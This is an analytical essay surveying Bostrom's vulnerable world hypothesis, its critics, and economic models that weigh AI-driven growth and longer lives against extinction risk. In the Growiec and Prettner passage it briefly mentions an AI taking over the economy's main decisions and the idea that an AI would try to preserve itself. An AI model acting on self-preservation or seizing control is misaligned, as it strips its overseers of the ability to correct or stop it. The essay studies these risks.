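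New products do not always make governments more cautious. AI became far more capable between 2023 and early 2026, while governments' joint declarations placed less emphasis on danger. An accident or an attack might affect governments differently from a product launch like ChatGPT, because it shows people a specific harm that somebody failed to prevent.

The four summits, the appointment of the UN panel and both rounds of the officials' survey all took place before the summer of 2026, so they cannot show whether incidents later that year influenced governments more than experts' warnings had. A rule issued within weeks of an incident may have been in preparation for months. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after the incident, a clause that addresses the same failure, or internal records in which officials gave the incident as their reason.

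## Bostrom's vulnerable world argument and where benefits enter it

Governments at the New Delhi summit relied on voluntary measures. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), published in *Global Policy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what people would have to do if someone invented a technology that such measures could not contain. The article covers technology in general, and AI appears in it both as a possible danger and as a tool for surveillance. It makes a philosophical argument without survey data, so it does not compare the views of different fields, but no single field has the evidence to judge the whole argument.

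### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

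Bostrom illustrates the luck with nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have asked his colleagues not to publish, but he would have had to tell them the secret to persuade them. A government could have closed physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have worked out why. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live under harsh surveillance, without glass or electricity.

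The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to carry out illegal acts.
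- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are substantially self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 flu combined. Bostrom set the threshold well below extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic prevention. His definition therefore includes a judgement about how much weight those objections deserve, and someone who objected more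 strongly to surveillance might want a higher threshold.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom uses easy nuclear weapons as an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, where destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly cause devastation. The more damage one attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions in that year, it would take only one successful group to cause the devastation.

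In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction. During the Cold War, missile submarines discouraged a surprise attack because the victim could still use them to retaliate. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whoever struck first would survive relatively unscathed, so mutual fear could start a war that neither side wanted. He suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could create a similar incentive if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

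A Type-2b vulnerability arises when many people each do a little damage. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the planet might have been heading for 15°C or 20°C of warming instead of 3°C, but each driver and factory owner would still have gained by burning fuel.

Type-0 covers accidents that nobody foresaw. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example, a physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into strange matter, an exotic form, and destroys the planet. Analysts consider the chance negligible, but they can be wrong. American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium that they had assumed would not contribute did. Bostrom reserves this type for cases in which even well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead, mistakenly believing that the benefits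 outweighed the costs.

### Four responses and the danger of tyranny

People could respond by restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, policing far more effectively, or building strong global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two have limited promise. He counts even scientific ideas and institutions as technology, so stopping technological development would mean stopping nearly all invention. He considers this unrealistic, and he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

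Changing motives would reduce the risk only modestly. Nobody knows how many would-be attackers a future black ball would require, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is a drop of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. The chance of devastation then falls by 0.3/6, or 5 percentage points, if the uncertainty spans six orders of magnitude, and by 10 points if it spans three. Bostrom himself suggests a reduction of 5% or 10%. Motives matter more where only a few states hold the dangerous technology. He remarks that a first-strike weapon would be much less alarming if the countries involved got along as well as Finland and Sweden do.

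Bostrom illustrates extremely effective policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that the system would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. It might stop individuals from building bombs, but it would not stop states from attacking each other. Bostrom thinks it could make war between them more likely, since strong control over their own citizens has helped governments fight the bloodiest wars. Preventing those wars would require a global institution that could compel states to cooperate.

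Bostrom accepts that both remedies could lead to tyranny. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could leave unconventional people with nowhere to hide. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better alternative. Bostrom also notes that his hypothesis doesn't rule out one dominant superpower imposing the necessary measures, even by illegitimate means.

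Waiting for a clear threat might avoid these dangers, but Bostrom doubts there would be time. A surveillance system would take many years to build, whereas a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. States could build the system in advance and keep it mostly switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use it. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. That is possible, but a panicking government would also find it easier to abuse a system that already existed.

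### Which fields can judge the premises

Bostrom does not set it out this way, but the case for strong prevention rests on four premises:

| Premise | Fields with relevant evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will invent a technology that makes mass destruction easy or rewarding | Engineering, physics, biology | Nobody can test a weapon that does not exist |
| Enough people or states would use it | Criminology and psychology for people, political science for states | The known cases are few and may not be typical |
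| Milder controls would fail, while strong policing and global governance would work | Political science | Nobody has tried either on this scale |
| The protection would be worth its cost | Economics for forgone benefits, political science for the risk of tyranny | The losses are of very different kinds |

Expertise on one premise is therefore a poor guide to the whole case. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred, which would be at least 8,200 people worldwide. If anyone could build the weapon, all of them would be dangerous. If only one person in 10,000 had the necessary skills, and skill were unrelated to motive, then on average fewer than one of those 8,200 could build it. The number of dangerous people depends on both engineers' estimates of difficulty and criminologists' estimates of motive, so a large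 error in either could reverse the conclusion.

Bostrom presents no data for his one-in-a-million figure, though he notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a good objection where one person would have to intend the whole catastrophe, but it is weaker if nuclear weapons are easy to make, because a few hundred people who each wanted to destroy one city would be enough to cause one.

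*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, questions whether small groups are becoming more destructive, noting that nobody has produced a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or similar threats. The lack of a trend is evidence against the claim that vulnerability is already rising, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, because the glass-and-battery bomb would not have shown up in any statistics before its invention. Sceptical and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration on AI risk similarly disagreed about how much to trust theory when past data show no warning signs.

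Global governance has a mixed record. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that the liberal international order has not addressed the threat of nuclear war. Bostrom estimates that countries spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, while decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. But he acknowledges that governments successfully dealt with damage to the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol.

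Preventing some dangers may not require a world government. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two rival states that must each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. The outcome depends on the expected harm from losing control of the system, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about the technology. Under some conditions, self-interest leads both states to pause. Under others, they could both pause but have trouble coordinating, or a race is the only stable outcome. The model uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, taken from surveys of experts. The political conclusion thus depends partly on a technical forecast, and the earlier surveys of AI researchers give little reason to think such forecasts are precise.

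### Why the hypothesis does not imply a halt

Under the hypothesis, devastation depends on technology continuing to develop while the semi-anarchic condition persists. Even if the hypothesis is true, people could keep developing technology and change that condition. Bostrom thinks effective policing and global governance would together protect against most vulnerabilities as technology develops. To choose between this, halting some research and accepting the risk, people would have to compare what they would lose under each option.

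Forgone benefits are among those drawbacks, but Bostrom discusses them mainly in a footnote, where he introduces the "bleeding world hypothesis". It holds that the world may be losing value at a significant rate until better technology arrives. People are dying of old age, others are suffering from things that future technology could prevent, and a natural disaster could destroy civilisation before it can protect itself. If these losses are large, delaying that technology does serious harm. Bostrom also cites the economist Chad Jones's model of how to balance growth against inventions that shorten lives.

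Whether someone should support worldwide surveillance can also depend on how likely she thinks it is to lead to tyranny, even if her view of the technology stays the same. Suppose she gives the hypothesis a 20% chance of being true, expects near-certain devastation if it is, and thinks surveillance would prevent half of the cases. Surveillance would then reduce the chance of devastation by about 10 percentage points. If she thought it carried a 15% risk of permanent global tyranny, and considered that as bad as devastation, she should oppose it. If she put that risk at 5%, she should support it, provided its other harms were small.

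Bostrom calls his argument a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning that it counts in their favour but other reasons may outweigh it. He leaves it to others to weigh the reasons for and against.

### A missile silo as hazard and defence

The comparison becomes harder when the same technology is both a danger and a protection. Bostrom's example is the hardened missile silo, which shields a missile from attack so that its owner can retaliate.

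Building more missile silos can make a country safer while making its rival less safe. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, all in silos, and one missile reliably destroys one silo. Either country could disarm the other by striking first. If one of them builds and fills another 100 silos, its rival can no longer disarm it, since 100 of its missiles would survive. But it can also destroy all of its rival's silos with 100 missiles and keep the other 100 in reserve.

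An engineer could study the concrete and steel of missile silos in detail without learning whether the silos make war more likely. That depends on how many each side has and what each believes about the other. Hiding missiles on submarines or mobile launchers is usually less destabilising, because a country does not need a huge arsenal for enough missiles to survive an attack.

AI is also both a hazard and a defence in Bostrom's argument. He lists it among the technologies that could give states a reason to attack first, but his panopticon needs AI to monitor billions of people. Slowing AI to avoid an arms race would therefore delay this protection. The protection is itself dangerous, because, as Bostrom imagines in another footnote, an AI police force would let a ruler kill much of the population without fear of revolt. He thinks, though, that the same technology would often reduce the ruler's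 reasons for doing so.

### Differential technological development

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. The principle would be useless if the colour of every ball came as a complete surprise, so Bostrom modifies the urn. He gives the balls textures that hint at their colours and ties some together with elastic, so that drawing one ball pulls out others.

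The principle can help even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, because the order matters. Suppose a new weapon carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each month until a defence is ready. If the defence arrives 24 months after the weapon, the total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. Delaying the weapon or speeding up the defence so that the gap is 12 months reduces the risk to about 11%. Bostrom uses similar reasoning against scientists who say that somebody else would make a dangerous discovery anyway. He argues that even a one-month delay could matter, and that a scientist whose work had no effect on the date of the discovery would be wasting time and money.

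Some choices about which technologies to develop seem easy to Bostrom. Using lasers to enrich uranium could make nuclear weapons easier to build, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear energy would compensate. Disease monitoring, air filtration and ways to detect secret weapons programmes are mainly protective. DNA synthesis is a harder case because biologists use it for ordinary research as well as for work that could be dangerous. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell synthesis as a service, so that individuals would not need their own machines. This would preserve much of the benefit while making misuse harder.

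The principle cannot remove a vulnerability if attack remains easier than defence however far technology advances. It also requires somebody to predict which technologies will be dangerous. The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom treats invention as too random and neglects this task. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and the connections between them, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can see dangerous branches in advance.

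The analogy with car mechanics is too optimistic, because mechanics learn from cars that people have already built and repaired many times. To show that people are too quick to call things impossible, Ćirković cites Orville Wright's claim that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. The claim also shows how badly experts can misjudge their own technology. A detailed map might also help attackers, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information.

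### Objections to surveillance

Ćirković's other concern is that surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If surveillance led to totalitarian rule, more people might come to hate humanity, and governments might respond with more surveillance. Ćirković relies on a novel and scholarship about totalitarian ideology, so the size of the effect is unknown. If Bostrom is right that halving the number of would-be attackers lowers the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly modest amount. A surveillance system that stopped nearly every attack could therefore still be worthwhile. By the same reasoning, Ćirković's own proposal to deradicalise people would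 achieve little.

Other critics worry about who would hold the power. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, argues that treating threats to humanity as national security matters could make them worse, and proposes that security policy protect humankind as a whole. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask in response whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Ćirković thinks they have misunderstood Bostrom, and that Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for tyranny only in proportion to the threat. This defence works only if governments measure the threat correctly and give up their new powers when it passes. Bostrom quotes a warning that a surveillance system would be difficult to dismantle.

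Readers also disagree about how much surveillance Bostrom endorses. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay by Maxwell Tabarrok, said that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. That reading is slightly too narrow, because Bostrom's article also says that a general ability to handle easy mass destruction would require worldwide surveillance, but either way the claim is conditional. Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording was sloppy but still thought even the narrow claim was wrong. Brewer, after weighing the costs and benefits, also concludes that worldwide surveillance is not a good idea as things stand, though someone could agree with her and still think the hypothesis is true.

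### Fragility without a black ball

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that civilisation could collapse even if the urn contained no black balls. Harmless inventions may come to depend on one another until a single shock brings down the whole system. If a system needs every part to work, and part *i* fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

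1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₙ)

If 100 parts each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. Manheim compares old farms, which needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, with modern ones, which depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory.

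Backups can greatly reduce the risk. If each of the 100 parts had an equally reliable spare that failed independently, the chance of system failure would fall to about 1%. But spares often share a weakness with the original parts, such as the same software or supplier. Firms have too little reason to pay for resilience, since a firm can lose only what it has, even if its collapse ruins many others. Moderate precautions can increase the eventual damage, because rarer failures give people time to build more on top of a weak system.

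Manheim's conclusion holds only if people cannot return to simpler systems, and if failures are rare enough for complexity to build up but spread or coincide when they occur. He accepts that the hypothesis would be wrong if new technologies favoured robustness over efficiency, if abundance made backups cheap, or if weak points became easy to find. Fragility is therefore a plausible danger, but Manheim has not shown that collapse is inevitable.

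If Manheim is right, better policing and kinder motives would not help, because a collapse can happen without anyone intending harm. Global governance and limits on development still could help, and he wants more research into technologies that make systems resilient. Officials who checked inventions for danger one at a time might approve every one that contributed to the collapse. They would also have trouble separating benefits from hazards, because firms make goods cheaper by removing the spare capacity that would have kept the system running after a shock.

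## Weighing growth and longer lives against extinction risk

Bostrom's vulnerable world argument doesn't specify how much benefit would justify how much risk. Several economic models and one philosophical paper address this question for AI by comparing growth, longer lives and extinction on a single scale. Their conclusions range from launching almost immediately to never building the most capable systems. Much of this variation comes from different assumptions about what people value and what would happen without AI.

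### When another year of AI is no longer worth the risk

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Chad Jones asked when people should keep developing AI rapidly and when they should stop. He set out the calculation in an earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

Suppose people use a powerful AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Each year of use also carries a probability d of human extinction, so the chance of surviving all T years is e^(−dT). Economists call the well-being that a person gets from a year of consuming c "utility", written u(c), and Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Society then chooses T to maximise

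e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The full formula multiplies this by population size and the discounted length of the future. Both affect every option equally, so they don't change which option is best.

Using the AI slightly longer has an expected cost of d × u(c), because everyone might die. It also brings a gain of g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Society should continue while the gain exceeds the cost, and stop when they are equal:

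u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, a ratio of roughly 6. Economists infer such values from how people trade money against small risks, such as by taking dangerous work for higher pay, so applying them to extinction is a large extrapolation.

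With g = 10% and d = 1%, g/d is 10. A year of life is worth only 6 at the start, so people should use the AI until growing wealth raises that value to 10. How long this takes depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Setting today's consumption at 1:

- **Relative risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility).** Utility is 6 + ln c, and so is the value of a year of life. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so consumption has risen e⁴, or about 55, times. At 10% a year this takes 4/0.10 = 40 years, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67%.
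- **Relative risk aversion of 2.** Utility is 7 − 1/c, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c = 11/7, so consumption has risen by 57%. This takes ln(11/7)/0.10, or about 4.5 years, and the chance of survival is 96%.

With relative risk aversion of 3, people should stop after 2.4 years, with consumption up 27% and a 98% chance of survival.

If the annual risk d is 2% instead of 1%, g/d is only 5. That is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so people should not use the AI at all, whatever their risk aversion. Using it is worthwhile only if d is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Risk aversion therefore affects how long people should use the AI, but not whether they should start. Jones acknowledges that he made up both risk figures for illustration.

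Treating T as a number of years is also a simplification. In the model, all the growth and danger arrive at once and the survivors consume the same amount forever, so T measures how intensively people use the AI.

### Why the curvature of utility matters

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. With relative risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In this second case, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only one-sixth better. Someone who could keep today's consumption forever should refuse a gamble on infinite consumption if the chance of extinction is above one in seven.

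Choosing between these curves is difficult because nobody has observed how people value consumption 55 times higher than today's. Jones prefers relative risk aversion above 1, partly because he finds it unappealing that logarithmic utility would justify almost any chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Testing an assumption by its implications is reasonable, but here it means that a moral judgement about extinction has influenced a choice that looks technical.

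A society unsure of its estimate of d would also lose little by stopping before the calculated optimum. Under logarithmic utility, using AI for the optimal 40 years raises expected utility from 6 to 6.7. Stopping after 20 years would raise it to 6.55, about 78% of the gain, and reduce the chance of extinction from 33% to 18%.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also assume that utility has a ceiling. They compare scenarios in which AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and either serves human interests or leads to human extinction, immediately or later. They conclude that society should pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI if that risk can't be eliminated.

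They find a high willingness to pay even without a ceiling on utility. Jones's figures help explain why. To remove a one-off 1% chance of extinction, someone with relative risk aversion of 2 would permanently give up about 5.7% of consumption, and someone with logarithmic utility about 5.8%. The two utility curves differ greatly at enormous levels of future wealth, but here both people are giving up part of what they already have. Whether society should spend that much also depends on how far safety research can reduce the risk, which is a technical question.

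Growiec and Prettner are economists, but some of their crucial premises come from philosophy and AI safety. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to preserve itself, and they expect any takeover to be irreversible. An economist who rejected those premises could accept their treatment of utility and still see much less need for safety spending.

### What longer lives are worth

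AI could also help people live longer, which changes Jones's results dramatically. In a second model, people decide once whether to adopt an AI that carries a one-off risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
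|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

A simple calculation explains most of the increase. Jones discounts future well-being by 1% a year plus the mortality rate, so if consumption stayed constant, the value of the future would be proportional to 1/0.02 = 50. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 66.7. A risk of 1 − 50/66.7 = 25% would cancel the gain, before counting any extra wealth. Extra years are worth so much because each adds a full year's utility, whereas each extra dollar adds less than the last.

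With relative risk aversion of 2 or 3, whether AI would halve mortality therefore matters far more than whether it would make people infinitely rich. The mortality question is medical, and economists have no special expertise in it. The table also assumes that only the dangerous AI could provide the longer lives. If a safer, more specialised system could find the same treatments, those treatments would not justify the extra risk.

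### Future generations

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. Jones lowered the discount rate so that later generations counted for much more. With infinite consumption and relative risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did not lengthen lives, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halved mortality, the acceptable risk rose from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would also live longer.

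The 91.2% figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that the birth rate stays constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling lifespans would still justify an extinction risk of up to 50%. The second is that without AI, mortality would stay at its current level forever.

Suppose instead that other research would achieve the same longevity a century later, and that civilisation could last 10,000 years. AI would then bring the benefits forward by a century, or 1% of that time. Even if life before those benefits had no value, someone who counted every century equally should accept an extinction risk of no more than 1%.

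The value of protecting future generations also depends on the other dangers they face. At a constant 0.1% chance of extinction each year, civilisation would last another 1,000 years on average, and a one-off 10% risk from AI would shorten that average by 100 years. If the annual chance were 1%, the average would be 100 years and the same AI risk would shorten it by only ten. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that such pessimism about the annual danger usually weakens the case for reducing existential risk. Someone who expects the danger to fall sharply after the next century or two can avoid his conclusion, because civilisation would then be likely to have a long future if it survived that period.

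### Existing hazards and the value of delay

Doing without AI carries risks too. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other existing hazards together had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, the risk over a century would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An AI that immediately removed all these hazards could carry a one-off risk of up to about 9.5% without lowering the chance of surviving the century.

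This compares using AI now with never using it, but people could also wait. Ten years of existing hazards would add about 1 percentage point to the risk. If safety research during that time cut the AI risk from 6% to 3%, the chance of surviving the century would rise from 94% to about 96%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the same two dangers. Waiting helps as long as another year reduces the risk from AI by more than existing hazards add, about 0.1 percentage points in this example.

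Jones left delay and safety research out of his model, although he noted that either might reduce the risk. Houlden's "The AI Dilemma" (2024) added the option of a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that his code had contained an error and that pauses were worthwhile under some assumptions in a corrected version.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to treating stagnation as safe. They distinguish state risk, which people face each year they remain at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from inventing something new. Goff (2025) notes that transition risk disappears once the new technology is established. Faster growth can reduce state risk by bringing protective technology sooner. It can also make people rich enough to give up more consumption for safety. In an earlier version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) describe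 the result as an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which the annual risk first rises with technology and then falls.

Growth can still be too fast. Suppose that at today's pace, existing dangers (state risk) carry a total risk of 8% before technology makes the world safe, and new inventions add 2% along the way. Doubling the pace would cut the 8% to 4%, because people would be exposed for half as long. But if each invention became more dangerous in proportion to the pace, the risk from inventions would double to 4%, for a total of about 8%. At four times today's pace, state risk would fall to 2% but the risk from inventions would reach 8%, bringing the total back to about 10%. 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026) quotes the 2025 paper's general point that the growth rate with the least risk may be limited but is always above zero if there is any state risk.

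How well the argument for growth applies to AI depends largely on the kind of risk AI poses. If the danger comes from launching the first superintelligence, launching it sooner does not shorten anyone's exposure to that danger and may leave less time for safety work. The argument would then support cheaper energy or better vaccines more clearly than faster AI.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume a planner who spends more on safety as society becomes richer. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which discussed a 2020 version of the paper, cited Carl Shulman's objection that this treats policy as a single decision by the whole world. Competing companies and governments may not use their wealth that way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in the 2024 paper that sufficiently extreme policy failures could offset the benefits of acceleration.

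### Counting only the people alive today

Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

People have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as

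(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%, close to what Jones found for halved mortality. The 97% therefore depends on an extraordinary medical forecast as well as on an ethical perspective.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Before the launch, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year, and afterwards at a rate m₁ of 0.07%. If the AI risk declines at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when it reaches

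(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

A 10% annual reduction corresponds to r = 0.105, which gives a threshold of 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is 8 months, which matches a table in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

The same formula can be used to maximise civilisation's chance of survival instead. m₀ then represents the 0.1% annual risk to civilisation rather than people's death rate, and m₁ is zero if superintelligence would remove that risk. The threshold falls to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105), or about 0.9%, and the best delay grows from 8 months to 29 years. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about half of the people alive today would die during that delay.

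Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is best read as an account of what one moral assumption, the person-affecting perspective, implies. He did not attempt an analysis that includes future generations, and in the LessWrong discussion of the paper he wrote that he would not argue that this perspective is correct or that he would endorse it overall.

Even for people alive today, he does not always favour an immediate launch. In one scenario, the risk starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by 1% a year. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay is 29 years. If they value all years equally, they should launch at once. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers could learn more during the pause because they would have the actual system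 to test.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Developers might continue in secret or move their work to the military, and governments might build oppressive systems to enforce the pause, or never end it. These dangers are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, considers Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has less time than a younger person to wait for the medical benefits, but he worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65.

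### Gradual adoption and irreversible harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a society that can introduce AI in one sector of the economy at a time. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot stop using it.

In their example, the initial chance that AI will prove disastrous is 20%. They took a 10% estimate of existential risk from AI Impacts' 2022 survey and doubled it to include lesser harms. They also assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using AI would then be unable to abandon it, and the harm in each would be between one and five times its output.

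Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one. Under Bayes' rule, the initial 20% estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The sectors where AI could do the least harm should therefore adopt it first, and the most dangerous ones last. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more in the calculation, so a short delay matters relatively little. This result applies only where the possible damage exceeds the technology's output. Where the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

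Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger over time, however widely people use AI. This assumption fits harms such as disinformation, which may become visible while adoption is still limited. It fits extinction less well, because ten years of using weaker systems without serious harm would reveal little about the danger from a far more capable one. They also measure harm as lost output, which they acknowledge may not work for existential risk.

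Their model gives a clearer reason for regulation than Jones's, which has a single planner and no companies. A firm that bears only part of the harm will adopt AI too early. A social media company might even profit from disinformation that damages democracy, so the most dangerous uses could come first. Governments could tax AI use according to the harm it might do, or keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

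### Who bears the risk without consenting

Even if extinction would be equally bad for everyone, people differ in how much they have to gain from AI. In Jones's model with relative risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the average American's. For someone with half the average consumption, this value is 2.5, so an AI that brought 10% growth would be worth starting at any extinction risk below 4% a year. For someone with twice the average, the value is 13 and the limit is about 0.8% a year. At a risk of 2%, the poorer person would accept and the richer one would refuse, but neither could opt out of the other's choice.

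Bostrom expects similar conflicts between age groups. Old and sick people have less time to wait for a cure, so he argues that they should usually prefer an earlier launch than young, healthy people. He also notes that many people care about relatives of other ages, which may bring their preferred launch dates closer together.

Developers' interests may differ from everyone else's. Binder finds that selfish actors who want to survive should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity, because they ignore what future generations would lose. A company's leaders could therefore take an excessive risk even if they estimated it honestly and expected to face it themselves.

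Delay also harms people who have not agreed to it. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of those who die during a pause might have lived to benefit from AI. If everyone had a veto, both launching AI and delaying it would be impossible. Societies normally deal with such conflicts by voting or through representatives, but no existing procedure lets everyone in the world take part, and people who have not been born cannot be consulted.

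### Where the answers come from

The assumption with the most influence on each answer often comes from a particular field:

| Work | Assumption that matters most | Field it comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | How quickly extra consumption loses value, and whether AI lengthens lives | Economics of growth and health | Acceptable one-off risk anywhere from 2% to 95% |
| Growiec and Prettner | Utility has a ceiling, and an AI takeover is irreversible | Economics; philosophy and AI safety | Spend heavily on safety, and perhaps do not build the AI |
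| Acemoglu and Lensman | Society learns about the danger by waiting | Economics of technology adoption | Adopt AI over several decades |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Stagnation is dangerous, and richer societies buy more safety | Economics of growth | Some growth usually lowers the total risk |
| Bostrom | Only people alive today count | Moral philosophy | Launch early in many cases, often after a short pause |

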